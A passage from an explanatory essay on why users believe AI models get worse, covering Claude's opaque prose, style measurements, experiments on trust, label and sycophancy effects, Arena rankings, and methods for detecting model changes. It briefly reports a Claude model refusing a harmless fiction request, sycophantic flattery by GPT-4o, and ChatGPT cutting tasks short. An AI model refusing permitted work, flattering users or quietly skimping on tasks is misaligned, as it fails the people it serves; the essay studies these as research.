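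Two other results count against this explanation. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) found that reinforcement learning often made the reasoning of the 14 models it examined unreadable, yet they returned to normal prose in their final answers. The Claude models were an exception, as their reasoning stayed readable too. When Every tested Fable 5.1 at several effort settings, more reasoning improved the writing. An introduction took 805 words at medium effort and 657 at extra-high, and the two highest settings it compared scored best. But Fable 5.1 was already a repaired model, so someone would need to repeat the test with Opus 5, asking it the same questions at low and high effort and having people read the answers.

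Cheaper serving is the least convincing explanation. Unlike the serving faults of 2025, Claudish arrived with new models and lasted until newer ones replaced them. Less precise arithmetic might make Claude worse at algebra, but it would hardly give Claude a consistent preference for terms from building and electronics. Cost could have influenced the style through a length penalty in training, but then the style would come from the weights, not from how Anthropic runs them. The short-lived word limits in Claude Code don't explain it either, because Anthropic withdrew them in April and the complaints continued through the summer.

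cmart also considers whether people chose the style themselves, through millions of comparisons in which someone thought one sentence sounded better than another. The blogger doubts this, because authors have had centuries to discover what readers like and did not end up writing like Claude. That argument is weaker than it looks. People who compare two short replies are not choosing what to read for an hour, and the flattering GPT-4o showed how quick ratings can favour something that people later dislike. Human ratings could well have produced the punchy sentences, which are easy to like at first. They are a poor explanation for jargon that people cannot understand.

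cmart calls Claude's voice "at least a semi-deliberate choice" by Anthropic, because other companies' models write more normally. But the blogger also points out that Anthropic's own articles do not sound like Claude at all. The company may simply want people to know that humans write its policy statements. Still, together with its promises to reduce the stock phrases, this makes it unlikely that Anthropic was aiming for Claudish.

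### Why the number of tells fell while the complaints grew

Graphite's measurements seem to contradict the complaints. The agency had ten models write articles on 9,974 topics, all with the same fixed prompt, and compared them with human articles on the same topics from before ChatGPT. It then counted "tells", meaning words, phrases and sentence patterns that a model used at least twice as often as people did. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, gives the counts for four versions of Opus:

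| Model | Number of tells |
|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 3,746 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3,059 |
| Opus 5 | 2,666 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2,548 |

The count fell by 13 percent between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, the period when Kernion and many users thought the writing got worse.

One reason is that Graphite asked for web articles. Claude wrote them without first spending hours fixing a program with a user, so it had no private labels to use and little reason to call a test "red". Clark and colleagues found weaker effects in single-prompt essays, which suggests that Graphite's articles would show Claude at its most readable.

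The method also misses some of the worst Claudish, because it counts only terms that recur often. In Graphite's published comparison of individual terms, each term had to appear in at least 250 articles by one of the models or by people. A phrase like "study-export retry guard" makes a reader stop and work out what it means, but the model will probably never use those exact words again, so the phrase cannot become a tell. A model's count of tells would therefore fall if it replaced a hundred familiar clichés with a thousand baffling new compounds.

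Finally, the count doesn't measure how strong each tell is. Opus 5.5 used "this matters" 116 times as often as people did, but the phrase counts as one tell, just as it would if the model had used it only twice as often. If a newer model stopped overusing 400 mild expressions but doubled its use of the 50 most annoying ones, its prose would be more irritating even though it had fewer tells.

Graphite made two other measurements, and both favour Opus 5.5 over Opus 5. The first, word-distribution divergence, compares how often a model and human writers use each individual word, with zero meaning no difference:

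| Writer | Divergence from human word use | Mannered prose (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.064 | 16.75 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.052 | 10.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.109 | 7.91 |
| Human articles | – | 6.65 |

Divergence ignores the order of words. "The house the contractors built" would score the same if shuffled into "built contractors the house the", so the score is weak evidence of whether a sentence is readable. GPT-6 Astra diverged further from human word use than Opus 5 did, although Claude's prose had acquired a nickname for being hard to follow. Gregory Druck, Graphite's chief AI officer, told Franzen that the study does not measure whether more human-like writing is better.

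Anthropic uses "mannered prose" to mean metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement, so this measure is more relevant to the complaints. Graphite had Opus 5 score articles on 1,000 of the topics for mannered prose. Opus 5 gave its own articles the highest score, which suggests it wasn't lenient towards its own style. Opus 5.5's score was 37 percent lower, but still about 1.6 times the score for human-written articles. Opus 5 could have misjudged the size of the difference, and a panel of human readers would be a useful check.

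Some individual habits changed much more than the overall style. Opus 5 used 2.92 em dashes per 1,000 words, while Opus 5.5 used only 0.015, far fewer than human writers use. Druck suspects that AI companies test for well-known signs of AI writing and train their models to avoid them, but the study cannot show this. Other habits grew stronger. Opus 5.5 wrote "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5, and "is especially helpful" 12 times as often.

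Overexposure to particular phrases may explain some of the annoyance with Claude's prose, but not why someone reading "verified red against the original" for the first time doesn't understand it. Druck told Franzen that asking a model to avoid mannered prose had worked well in his own writing. That instruction should reduce the metaphors, but a user who doesn't know what "the retry guard" is will still have to ask.

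## Experiments on how people judge a chatbot's character

Users who complain about a new version often describe a personality as well as a fault. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) describes asking Claude for help with a short story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on some religious claims. Claude refused, even after Grush explained that this was fiction. Grush found it "very defensive" and wondered whether it had "gotten sick of my pointless questions". When Grush sent the same prompts to the same model, Sonnet 5, in a new conversation, it wrote the scenario without objecting.

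### Which cues people use

People can form an opinion of a chatbot's character from a single conversation, even on traits for which they have almost no evidence. In a preliminary study for *Robots with Attitudes* (2025), participants read one chat with either an agreeable or a disagreeable chatbot and then filled in a standard personality questionnaire about the chatbot. They rated the agreeable one as more agreeable, but also as more conscientious (5.5 against 4.33 on a seven-point scale), more emotionally stable (5.39 against 3.33) and more intelligent. Psychologists call this a halo effect. Users who find a new version brusque may likewise think it careless, even if it hasn't made any mistakes.

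People judge one another largely by warmth (friendliness and good intentions) and competence. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, varied both in one chatbot. They instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in all nine combinations, and 58 people had 18 short exchanges with it. The table shows how much ratings on a seven-point scale rose between the minimal and maximal levels:

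| What the researchers raised | Human-likeness | Trust | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Competence | No significant effect | 2.31 | 3.02 |

Based on these figures, a new version that was just as capable but colder would keep most of its users' trust while seeming much less like a person. Many people said something similar about GPT-5. Most of the gain from warmth came between the minimal and medium levels, so making a friendly assistant effusive would add little. But the instructions changed tone, content and emotional expression together, so the experiment can't show which of these made the difference.

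Other researchers have tried to isolate single cues, such as hedging. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) replaced words like "might" and "perhaps" with "likely" or "definitely" and kept the rest of the explanation the same. It cites earlier research in which hedged wording lowered trust and confident wording raised it, even when the answer was wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) also found that uncertain wording in an explanation changed readers' confidence in the answer. A developer who trains a model to admit doubt may therefore make it seem less capable when it is only being more honest.

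Warnings can affect how people judge a chatbot's motives. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on health questions, people who saw warnings about the risks had less faith in the model's competence, integrity and benevolence. Doubting its competence is reasonable, but a warning about errors is not evidence about its intentions.

The length of an answer influences how carefully people check it. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) varied the length and correctness of a model's answers and found that people were more likely to adopt the model's mistake after a short or long answer than after one of medium length. A new version that writes longer answers could therefore seem more reliable to people who would have caught the same error in a medium-length answer.

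It is hard to change one cue without changing another. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it refers to the user's own situation. The personal details also made its answers 21 words longer and easier to read. The effect on persuasion was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for either length or readability. A similar problem affects any comparison of two versions of an assistant, because they usually differ in dozens of ways.

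Disagreeing with users can make a chatbot seem biased. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had people discuss topics such as gun control with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or one with no special instructions, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, they report that participants considered the disagreeing chatbot highly biased and the agreeing one unbiased. A company that reduces flattery can therefore expect some users to complain that the assistant has become opinionated.

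People can recognise flattery if it is strong and someone asks them about it. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. The gap was also very large for uncritical agreement (2.17) and obsequiousness (1.85). It was much smaller for excitement (0.46), so enthusiasm is apparently a minor part of what people mean by flattery.

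### What people expect from a name

Users usually know which version they are talking to, and they have often read about it first. In 2023, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave people different descriptions of the same chatbot and found that the description changed how trustworthy they thought it was. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), Morabito, McDonald and colleagues tested whether such effects persist with actual use.

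The study's 162 participants each worked with one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Beforehand, they saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of them, the page described the model they were about to use. For another third, it described a better model from the same company, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5. For the rest, it described a worse one. Everyone then recreated an image, wrote a message applying for a sales job and invented funny phrases to fit sets of initials.

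Before they started, people in the oversold group rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 in the undersold group. After the three tasks, the two groups' ratings were closer, but the oversold group's were still higher. The design probably understates this gap, because nobody could oversell the best model or undersell the worst, so the oversold group had weaker models on average.

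The label did not significantly affect the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model people actually used. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores agreed only modestly with those of human judges, though about as well as the judges agreed with one another. Whether the model had met people's expectations predicted how their opinion of it changed, but the quality of their work did not.

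An enthusiastic launch could therefore raise people's opinion of a new version at first and make them more likely to feel let down later. Even the group with accurate descriptions became slightly less impressed. A user whose opinion fell in this way might report a decline even though the model had not changed. But Morabito and colleagues followed people for only one session, so they could not tell whether the effect of a label fades or grows over weeks.

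Labels also changed how people worked. In the task with the initials, the oversold group sent more messages but kept them shorter, and their final phrases were about twice as similar to the model's wording. The undersold group wrote longer messages and collaborated more. Since a model's replies depend on what the user writes, a person who believes an assistant has got worse may start to get different answers from it.

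Experiments with fake AI assistance show that high expectations do not always carry over into later ratings, though they did in one 2022 study. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, people solved word puzzles with a sham system that supposedly adapted to their bodies. They expected to do better with it and still believed afterwards that it had helped, but they made as many errors as before.

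von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, tried a similar deception with an ordinary computer mouse. They told 28 students that machine learning would correct jerky movements in one round, and that a sensor under the left hand would guide the cursor in another. They even staged a connection error to make the software seem real. The students expected to do better in both rounds. After 675 clicks each, neither their accuracy and speed nor their ratings of the mouse's usability differed from those with the plain mouse. With so few participants, however, the study could detect only medium or large effects.

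*AI enhances our performance* (2023) found the opposite pattern. People worked faster and better when they believed an AI system was helping them, even if the researchers had told them to expect it to perform poorly. The studies used different tasks, which may explain some of the disagreement. Someone clicking on targets can see each hit or miss, so an advertisement can do little to change their judgment. People get no such feedback when they judge whether a chatbot's joke was clever or its sympathy sincere, and Morabito and colleagues found the largest effects of labels in their most open-ended task. That task also came last, so the effects may simply have grown over the session.

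### GPT-4o against GPT-5 without labels

Blind comparisons hide the models' names, which removes much of the effect of people's expectations. After the protests over GPT-5, Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations to AI developers, paid 490 people to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They wrote their own prompts, on subjects such as venting and sensitive life advice, and received a reply from each model in random order. Across 850 conversations, they preferred GPT-4o in 48 percent and GPT-5 in 43 percent, with 9 percent ties.

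The preference for GPT-4o is not very clear, although Surge AI calls it a "clear preference". Without the ties, GPT-4o won about 408 comparisons and GPT-5 about 366. If people had liked the two models equally, chance would still have produced a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The result is better evidence that opinion was divided, even on the emotional subjects where GPT-4o was supposed to be strongest.

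The evaluators' comments show that people can interpret the same cue very differently. When GPT-4o told someone with no luck in dating that they were worthy of love just as they were, the evaluator found this slightly sycophantic and preferred GPT-5's practical suggestions. Another evaluator felt that GPT-4o had sensed the vulnerability in a prompt and answered like a friend, whereas GPT-5 had satisfied only a "need for logic". Some thought GPT-4o was dismissive because it asked no follow-up questions. GPT-5 seemed a better listener because it did ask them, but its offers tended to follow the same formula. The evaluators found over half of each model's replies robotic, often because they used bullet points in what should have felt like a chat with a friend.

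VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes a similar test that an anonymous developer put online for the public. Visitors chose between unlabelled replies over 5, 10 or 20 rounds and learned at the end which model they had favoured. Among those who posted their results on social media, a slight majority had preferred GPT-5.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Surge AI's result. The website covered everything from creative writing to technical problems, and its developer had instructed both models to write short replies without formatting, because otherwise people could easily tell which was which. The instruction also removed part of what people liked or disliked about each model, so anyone who missed GPT-4o's long, emoji-filled replies couldn't vote for them.

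One person's result on the website was also weak evidence of their taste. Someone with no preference would still pick one model or the other at least 12 times in about half of all 20-round tests. A score of 15 to 5 would be much more convincing, since chance produces a result at least that lopsided only about 4 percent of the time.

The posted results cannot show what share of ChatGPT's users preferred either model, because the voters were self-selected. People who took the test had heard about the controversy, and those who got a surprising result had more reason to post it. Still, each model had voters who preferred it when the names were hidden, so loyalty to the name "GPT-4o" cannot explain all of the protest. None of these tests could measure the loss of a months-long conversation or a familiar companion, which mattered to many people in the #keep4o campaign.

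### Arena's corrections for style

The largest blind vote takes place on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, receive replies from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Arena turns these votes into a ranking. In the usual statistical model, each AI model has a strength β, and the probability that A beats B is

1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

A model could do well in this ranking because its answers are correct or because they are long and nicely formatted. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group behind the site, tried to separate the two by adding a term for style, γz. Here z is the difference in some feature between the two replies, such as their length, and γ is how much that difference influences the vote. The probability becomes

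1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

For length, LMSYS divided the difference between the two replies' token counts by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens is therefore small between replies of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) but large between replies of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33). LMSYS then rescaled these values to compare features.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of z is a standard deviation, as is usual, a reply longer by that amount would win 56 percent of votes against an equally good one. A reply with one standard deviation more lists would win less than 51 percent. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because replies with lists also tend to be long.

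The correction moved some models a long way in the overall ranking:

| Model | Rank by votes alone | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

Claude's reputation among users had been better than its rank, and the correction explained some of the difference. LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. A long answer may win because it includes a useful explanation, and then the correction takes away credit the model deserved.

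Arena later added tone and emojis to the analysis, using an AI model to classify each chatbot's tone. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent. Neutral replies lost to every tone except mildly negative. Even very negative replies beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. The coefficients in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* show that the number of emojis made almost no difference once the analysis accounted for the other features. Users who miss GPT-4o's emojis may therefore be missing the cheerful sentences around them.

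*Feedback Forensics* (2025) looked for a wider range of traits in Arena's votes. Voters tended to favour structured, wordy, confident and factually correct replies, and to reject replies that were concise or expressed uncertainty. Training an assistant to win such votes would probably make it wordier and more confident, two changes that users complain about after an update.

Arena's voters are self-selected too, and they decide what to ask, so the ranking reflects their tastes and prompts. Hiding the models' names makes the comparison between two replies fair, but it doesn't make the voters representative. Companies can also exploit the system. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some had tested models privately on Arena and disclosed only selected scores.

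GPT-5 Chat came first in another such ranking on 20 September 2025, six weeks after the protests began, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*. Scale AI, which also sells data to AI developers, has people compare replies during their own conversations and corrects the results for length, formatting and loading time.

### The overexposure hypothesis

In July 2026, while people were complaining about Claude's dense prose, some suggested that the readers had changed more than the writing. On this view, people tire of mannerisms they see every day, so a model's prose seems to get worse even when it has stayed the same or improved.

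People usually come to like something more after seeing it a few times, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. *Headlines win elections*, a study of fictitious news and voting, notes that the effect appears reliably after about ten exposures but can reverse for some kinds of material, especially after 30 or more. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* summarises one explanation, that familiarity is pleasant at first because it signals safety, but then becomes boring. People may get bored sooner with simple things than with complex ones.

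A stock phrase is a very simple piece of prose. If an assistant uses one in a third of its replies, someone who reads 20 replies a day will have seen it 30 times by the fifth day. They will also see it in other people's emails and posts. But the experiments on repetition mostly used things like pictures and names, so the figure of 30 may not apply to phrases.

Overexposure can also reveal a flaw that is invisible in any one text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) studied people who were very good at recognising AI writing. One of them noticed that AI models kept using the same names, and 63.3 percent of GPT-4o's articles and 70 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's included someone named Emily or Sarah. Either name seems fine in a single article, but a reader who is annoyed by it after fifty has noticed a real habit that the model had from the start.

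Once people have noticed a word, it also seems more common because they are paying attention to it, an effect called the frequency illusion. In May 2026, the programmer Armin Ronacher described using the word "substrate" and then finding it everywhere, and suspected this illusion. But the impression was at least partly correct, since Ronacher's coding assistant did overuse the word and Google Trends showed a rise in searches for it.

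Blind reading tests give the hypothesis some support. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants found the AI-written text easier to read than the human one in about 70 percent of pairs. They also tended to assume that a person had written the more readable text. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found that college-educated readers generally preferred AI excerpts to those of expert writers for quality, although detection software could easily identify the AI text. The marks of AI writing evidently don't put people off in short, unlabelled passages. However, both studies compared AI with people rather than an old model with a new one.

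Besides the sentences by Claude that baffled people on first reading, there are two good reasons to doubt that overexposure is the whole explanation. People should tire of a style gradually and at different times, but many complaints begin when a new version is released. Some mannerisms have also become more common. *Is AI getting worse at writing?* (Fogarty, 2026) cites a count by the company Parse, which gave the same 1,500 prompts to four ChatGPT models and found that the share of answers containing "I'd" rose sharply from older to newer versions.

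Fogarty also quotes Jared Friedman of the startup investor Y Combinator, who says models have "actually gotten worse at writing" because the rewards that make them good at code flatten their style. An Anthropic engineer gave a similar explanation for Claude, but Friedman was inviting startups to apply for funding and offered no measurements. Parse's count doesn't show that the writing got worse either, since a model that uses "I'd" more often may still write better. Both explanations can also be true, because people tire of a phrase faster when it becomes more common.

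An experiment could separate them by controlling what people read. Researchers would recruit people who seldom use AI and have half of them read replies from an older model every day for two weeks, while the other half read replies from its successor. Everyone would then rate new, unlabelled replies by both models to the same prompts. Suppose that fresh, good prose gets 6 points out of 7, that two weeks of exposure to a model costs it one point, and that a real decline in the newer model's writing would also cost one point:

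| What is true | Older-model readers' ratings (old, new) | Newer-model readers' ratings (old, new) |
|---|---|---|
| Overexposure only | 5, 6 | 6, 5 |
| Real decline only | 6, 5 | 6, 5 |
| Both | 5, 5 | 6, 4 |

If only overexposure mattered, each group would rate the model it had been reading lower, whereas if only the writing had declined, both groups would prefer the older model by the same amount. If the two versions share mannerisms, reading one could tire people of both, so a third group should spend the two weeks reading human prose. The researchers should also ask participants questions about the content of each reply, to distinguish prose that bores people from prose they can't follow.

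Random assignment is harder than comparing existing heavy users with newcomers, but it is important here because heavy users are more likely to be programmers or professional writers, whose tastes may differ for other reasons. In the study of AI excerpts, readers with a master's degree in creative writing favoured AI prose less than other readers did, even when the AI had been trained on an author's books and no longer had its usual mannerisms.

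### Luck and selective posting

Some users will see a dramatic decline even if neither the model nor their taste has changed. Suppose a model succeeds at 80 percent of tasks, and a million people each give it 20 tasks in a week. On average they will see 16 successes. The probability of seeing exactly k successes is

C(20, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tasks succeed. Adding up the probabilities for 0 to 12 successes gives 3.2 percent. About 32,000 people will therefore have 12 successes or fewer, and to them the model will seem to fail at least two times in five. Meanwhile, about 11,500 people will see it succeed at everything.

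The contrast between weeks can be even more persuasive. About 206,000 people will have at least 18 successes in the first week, and some 6,600 of them will have 12 or fewer in the second. It will seem to them that an excellent assistant has become a poor one. Of the 32,000 who had a bad first week, only about 1,000 will have another. The others may conclude that the company has quietly repaired the model, particularly if they complained.

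Real tasks are less independent than this. Someone who spends a week on one difficult program may fail repeatedly for the same reason, so long bad runs are probably more common than calculated.

People then decide whether to post about their week. If 5 percent of the 32,000 unlucky users complain in public and 0.1 percent of everyone else says that the model is working normally, they will post 1,600 complaints and 968 reassurances. Then 62 percent of the posts would describe a bad run, although only 3 percent of users had one. Social networks may widen the gap, because an angry post with a screenshot usually attracts more replies than one saying that the model is working normally.

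The posts can also influence what other users notice. Someone who has read that Claude is getting worse may pay more attention to its next mistake and remember earlier ones, which would otherwise have seemed like ordinary slips. The experiment by Morabito and colleagues suggests that good results would only partly correct this expectation.

Grush's article included a reader poll on whether Claude had started pushing back harder. Of 168 votes, 36 percent said it had become far too preachy, 14 percent had run into a problem once or twice, and 39 percent had seen none. The voters had opened an article about how the latest models were ruining Claude, so the poll can't show how common the problem was among Claude's users. Grush also repeated the same prompts in a new conversation, which was a better check, but two attempts are too few to estimate how often a model refuses. One refusal and one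 acceptance would occur in about a third of such pairs if the model refused a fifth of the time, and in half of them if it refused half the time.

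## Measuring whether a model has changed

Thousands of users can come to believe by chance alone that a model has declined, and few of them have kept enough old replies to check. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure whether models have changed. Two early attempts drew a lot of attention but showed much less than people thought.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users believed that GPT-4 had got worse, and a study seemed to confirm this. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared OpenAI's March and June snapshots of GPT-4. The researchers asked each snapshot whether 500 numbers, such as 17077, were prime, and told it to think step by step. The March snapshot was nearly always right and the June snapshot nearly always wrong. They also gave both snapshots 50 easy programming problems and sent the replies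 directly to an automatic judge, which accepted 52 percent of the March programs and 10 percent of the June ones.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) identified a flaw in the first test. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered yes would have got full marks. They then tested the snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. Across both tests, the March snapshot called nearly every number prime, while the June snapshot called nearly every number composite. Both usually skipped the divisions needed to check. For 19997, the March snapshot listed the 30-odd primes it needed to try, then stated without trying them that none divided the number.

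Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, chosen at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84 percent to 51.1 percent, which is about what random guessing would score. But about 67 percent of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5, so a model that called those composite and everything else prime would also score about 84 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors for this reason. The March snapshot's score therefore doesn't show that it did more than look at the last digit, though it may have.

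The programming result came from a change in formatting. The June snapshot wrapped its programs in marks that make them display as code on a web page, and the judge treated the marks as errors. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June snapshot solved 70 percent of the problems, while the March snapshot still solved 52 percent. GPT-4 had become better at these problems but worse at following the instruction to write "the code only".

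Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do given a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, which is what it does with a particular prompt. Developers often repeat the training that shapes behaviour, so behaviour should change more than capability. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that nobody had shown a loss of capability. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American for its article *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse.

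Users could still reasonably complain despite this distinction. The average reply to the prime-number questions shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June snapshot didn't show its steps as requested. GPT-4 answered 22.1 percent of the opinion-survey questions, down from 97.6 percent. A program that relied on the old behaviour would break, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it is little comfort to hear a different prompt would still work.

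### The winter claim

In December 2023 users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, and some wondered whether it had learned from people to slow down before the holidays. In a post that Willison quotes, the developer Rob Lynch describes testing this on GPT-4 Turbo by giving it the same programming task repeatedly, with a system prompt that put the date in either May or December. The 477 replies for May averaged 4,298 characters and the 477 for December averaged 4,086, about 5 percent fewer. A t-test, the standard check on whether two averages differ by more than chance, gave a probability below one in four million that chance alone would produce a gap this large.

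Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, tried to reproduce the result and couldn't. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, Arawjo also pointed out that the lengths of ChatGPT's replies do not follow the bell curve that a t-test assumes. This objection matters less with 477 replies in each group, because averages of that many values follow a bell curve quite closely even when the values themselves don't.

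The failed replication is not decisive either. Lynch's figures imply that reply length typically varied by about 630 characters. A replication would need roughly 140 replies for each date to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 212 characters.

The better reason for doubt is that Lynch tested one task and two months. Any edit to a system prompt might lengthen or shorten the replies a little. If May and June had differed by as much as May and December, the holidays would have nothing to do with it, so the experiment needed all twelve months and several tasks. And slightly shorter programs are a poor explanation for refusals to finish a task, which some users had also reported. OpenAI said the laziness "certainly isn't intentional", as quoted in Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*

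### Why the same prompt gives different replies at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always pick the most likely token, but in practice the same prompt can still give different replies when the model hasn't changed. A difference between replies therefore doesn't prove that the model has changed, so detecting a change still requires statistics.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, describes a test that sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different replies, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 of the 1,000 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

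The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which ranks first, and the rest of the reply then differs too.

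Thinking Machines found that when a model writes a reply, the order in which the chip adds numbers depends on how many requests the server processes in one batch, which in turn depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. A user can therefore get a different reply at a busy hour even though nobody has changed the model. Many engineers had assumed that the order varies because the parallel parts of a chip finish at unpredictable times, but a server that receives exactly the same batch of requests produces exactly the same numbers.

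When Thinking Machines made the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a test with a smaller model, this increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent for a similar method, so a company has a good reason not to use these methods for everyone.

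This kind of rounding has no obvious tendency to make an assistant colder or less capable. But it can make replies differ even at temperature zero, so a difference between two replies isn't evidence that the model has changed. A tester has to compare many replies from each version.

### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to make that comparison for whole replies. The test compares a sample of replies from a reference with a sample from the endpoint under test (an endpoint is an address at which a company serves a particular model). The reference can be a published set of weights that the tester runs, or the same service at an earlier date. The tester sends both the same prompts, with the same settings, and collects N replies from each. The test's hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution, meaning that each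 possible reply is as likely from one source as from the other.

The next step is to score how similar two replies are. The score k is zero if they answer different prompts. Otherwise it is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then combines the scores into an estimate of a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = [Σ k(p, p′) + Σ k(q, q′)] / (N(N − 1)) − 2 Σ k(p, q) / N²

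Here p and p′ are two different replies from the reference, q and q′ are two different replies from the endpoint, and each sum runs over all such pairs. The formula adds the average similarity within each sample and subtracts twice the average similarity between the samples. If nothing has changed, a new reply resembles an old one as much as two old ones resemble each other, and the result is close to zero.

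Suppose a tester asks an assistant for help four times before an update and four times after it, and looks only at the first two words of each reply. Before the update, three replies begin with "Yes, certainly" and one with "Yes, gladly". After it, three begin with "Sure, certainly" and one with "Sure, gladly".

| Replies compared | Average number of matching words |
|---|---|
| Two old replies | 1.5 |
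| Two new replies | 1.5 |
| An old and a new reply | 0.625 |

The MMD is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 × 0.625 = 1.75.

To find out whether 1.75 is large, the tester uses a permutation test. If the versions were the same, the labels "old" and "new" would be arbitrary, and any other division of the eight replies into two groups of four would be equally likely. Of the 70 possible divisions, only two give an MMD of 1.75, the real one and the same one with the labels swapped. The next highest value is 0.58. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed, is therefore 2/70, or 2.9 percent. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 5 percent. When there are thousands of possible divisions, a computer tries a random selection.

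Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered by reducing the precision of the weights or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as AI-written. Using an average of ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test detected the change in a median of 77.4 percent of trials across the alterations. It also often detected a short round of training on computer code, although the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia. Training for one purpose had changed how the model wrote about something else, as happened with ChatGPT's goblins.

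The test works much better for some models than for others. It almost always detected when Llama 3.1 8B was running at the lowest precision tested. It detected the same change in Google's Gemma 2 9B only 12 percent of the time, compared with a false-alarm rate of about 6 percent.

The test cannot detect some differences because it scores each position in the reply separately. If one version produces "Yes, certainly" half the time and "Sure, gladly" the other half, while another alternates between "Yes, gladly" and "Sure, certainly", both use the same words equally often at each position, so even a million replies would not reveal the difference. The test may also register a large distance between replies that a reader would find nearly identical. For example, adding "Well" to the start of every reply moves all the later words along by one place.

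In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run the real model themselves as the reference. They accepted two common levels of precision as genuine and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Eleven of the 31 endpoints served something measurably different from Meta's weights. Perplexity failed every test. When asked to continue an article that mentioned a book of interviews, its Llama 3 8B gave nearly the same publisher and year in each of three published samples, while the reference model's answers varied. By the MMD, Perplexity's version was about as far from the real Llama 3 8B as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Together AI passed every test. Percy Liang, who did the research at Stanford, co-founded that company, but the team published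 its data and code, so others can check the results.

An endpoint can differ without being worse. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. GPT and Claude are harder to test because outsiders have no weights to use as a reference and need replies saved before the suspected change.

### Cheaper tests that can run all year

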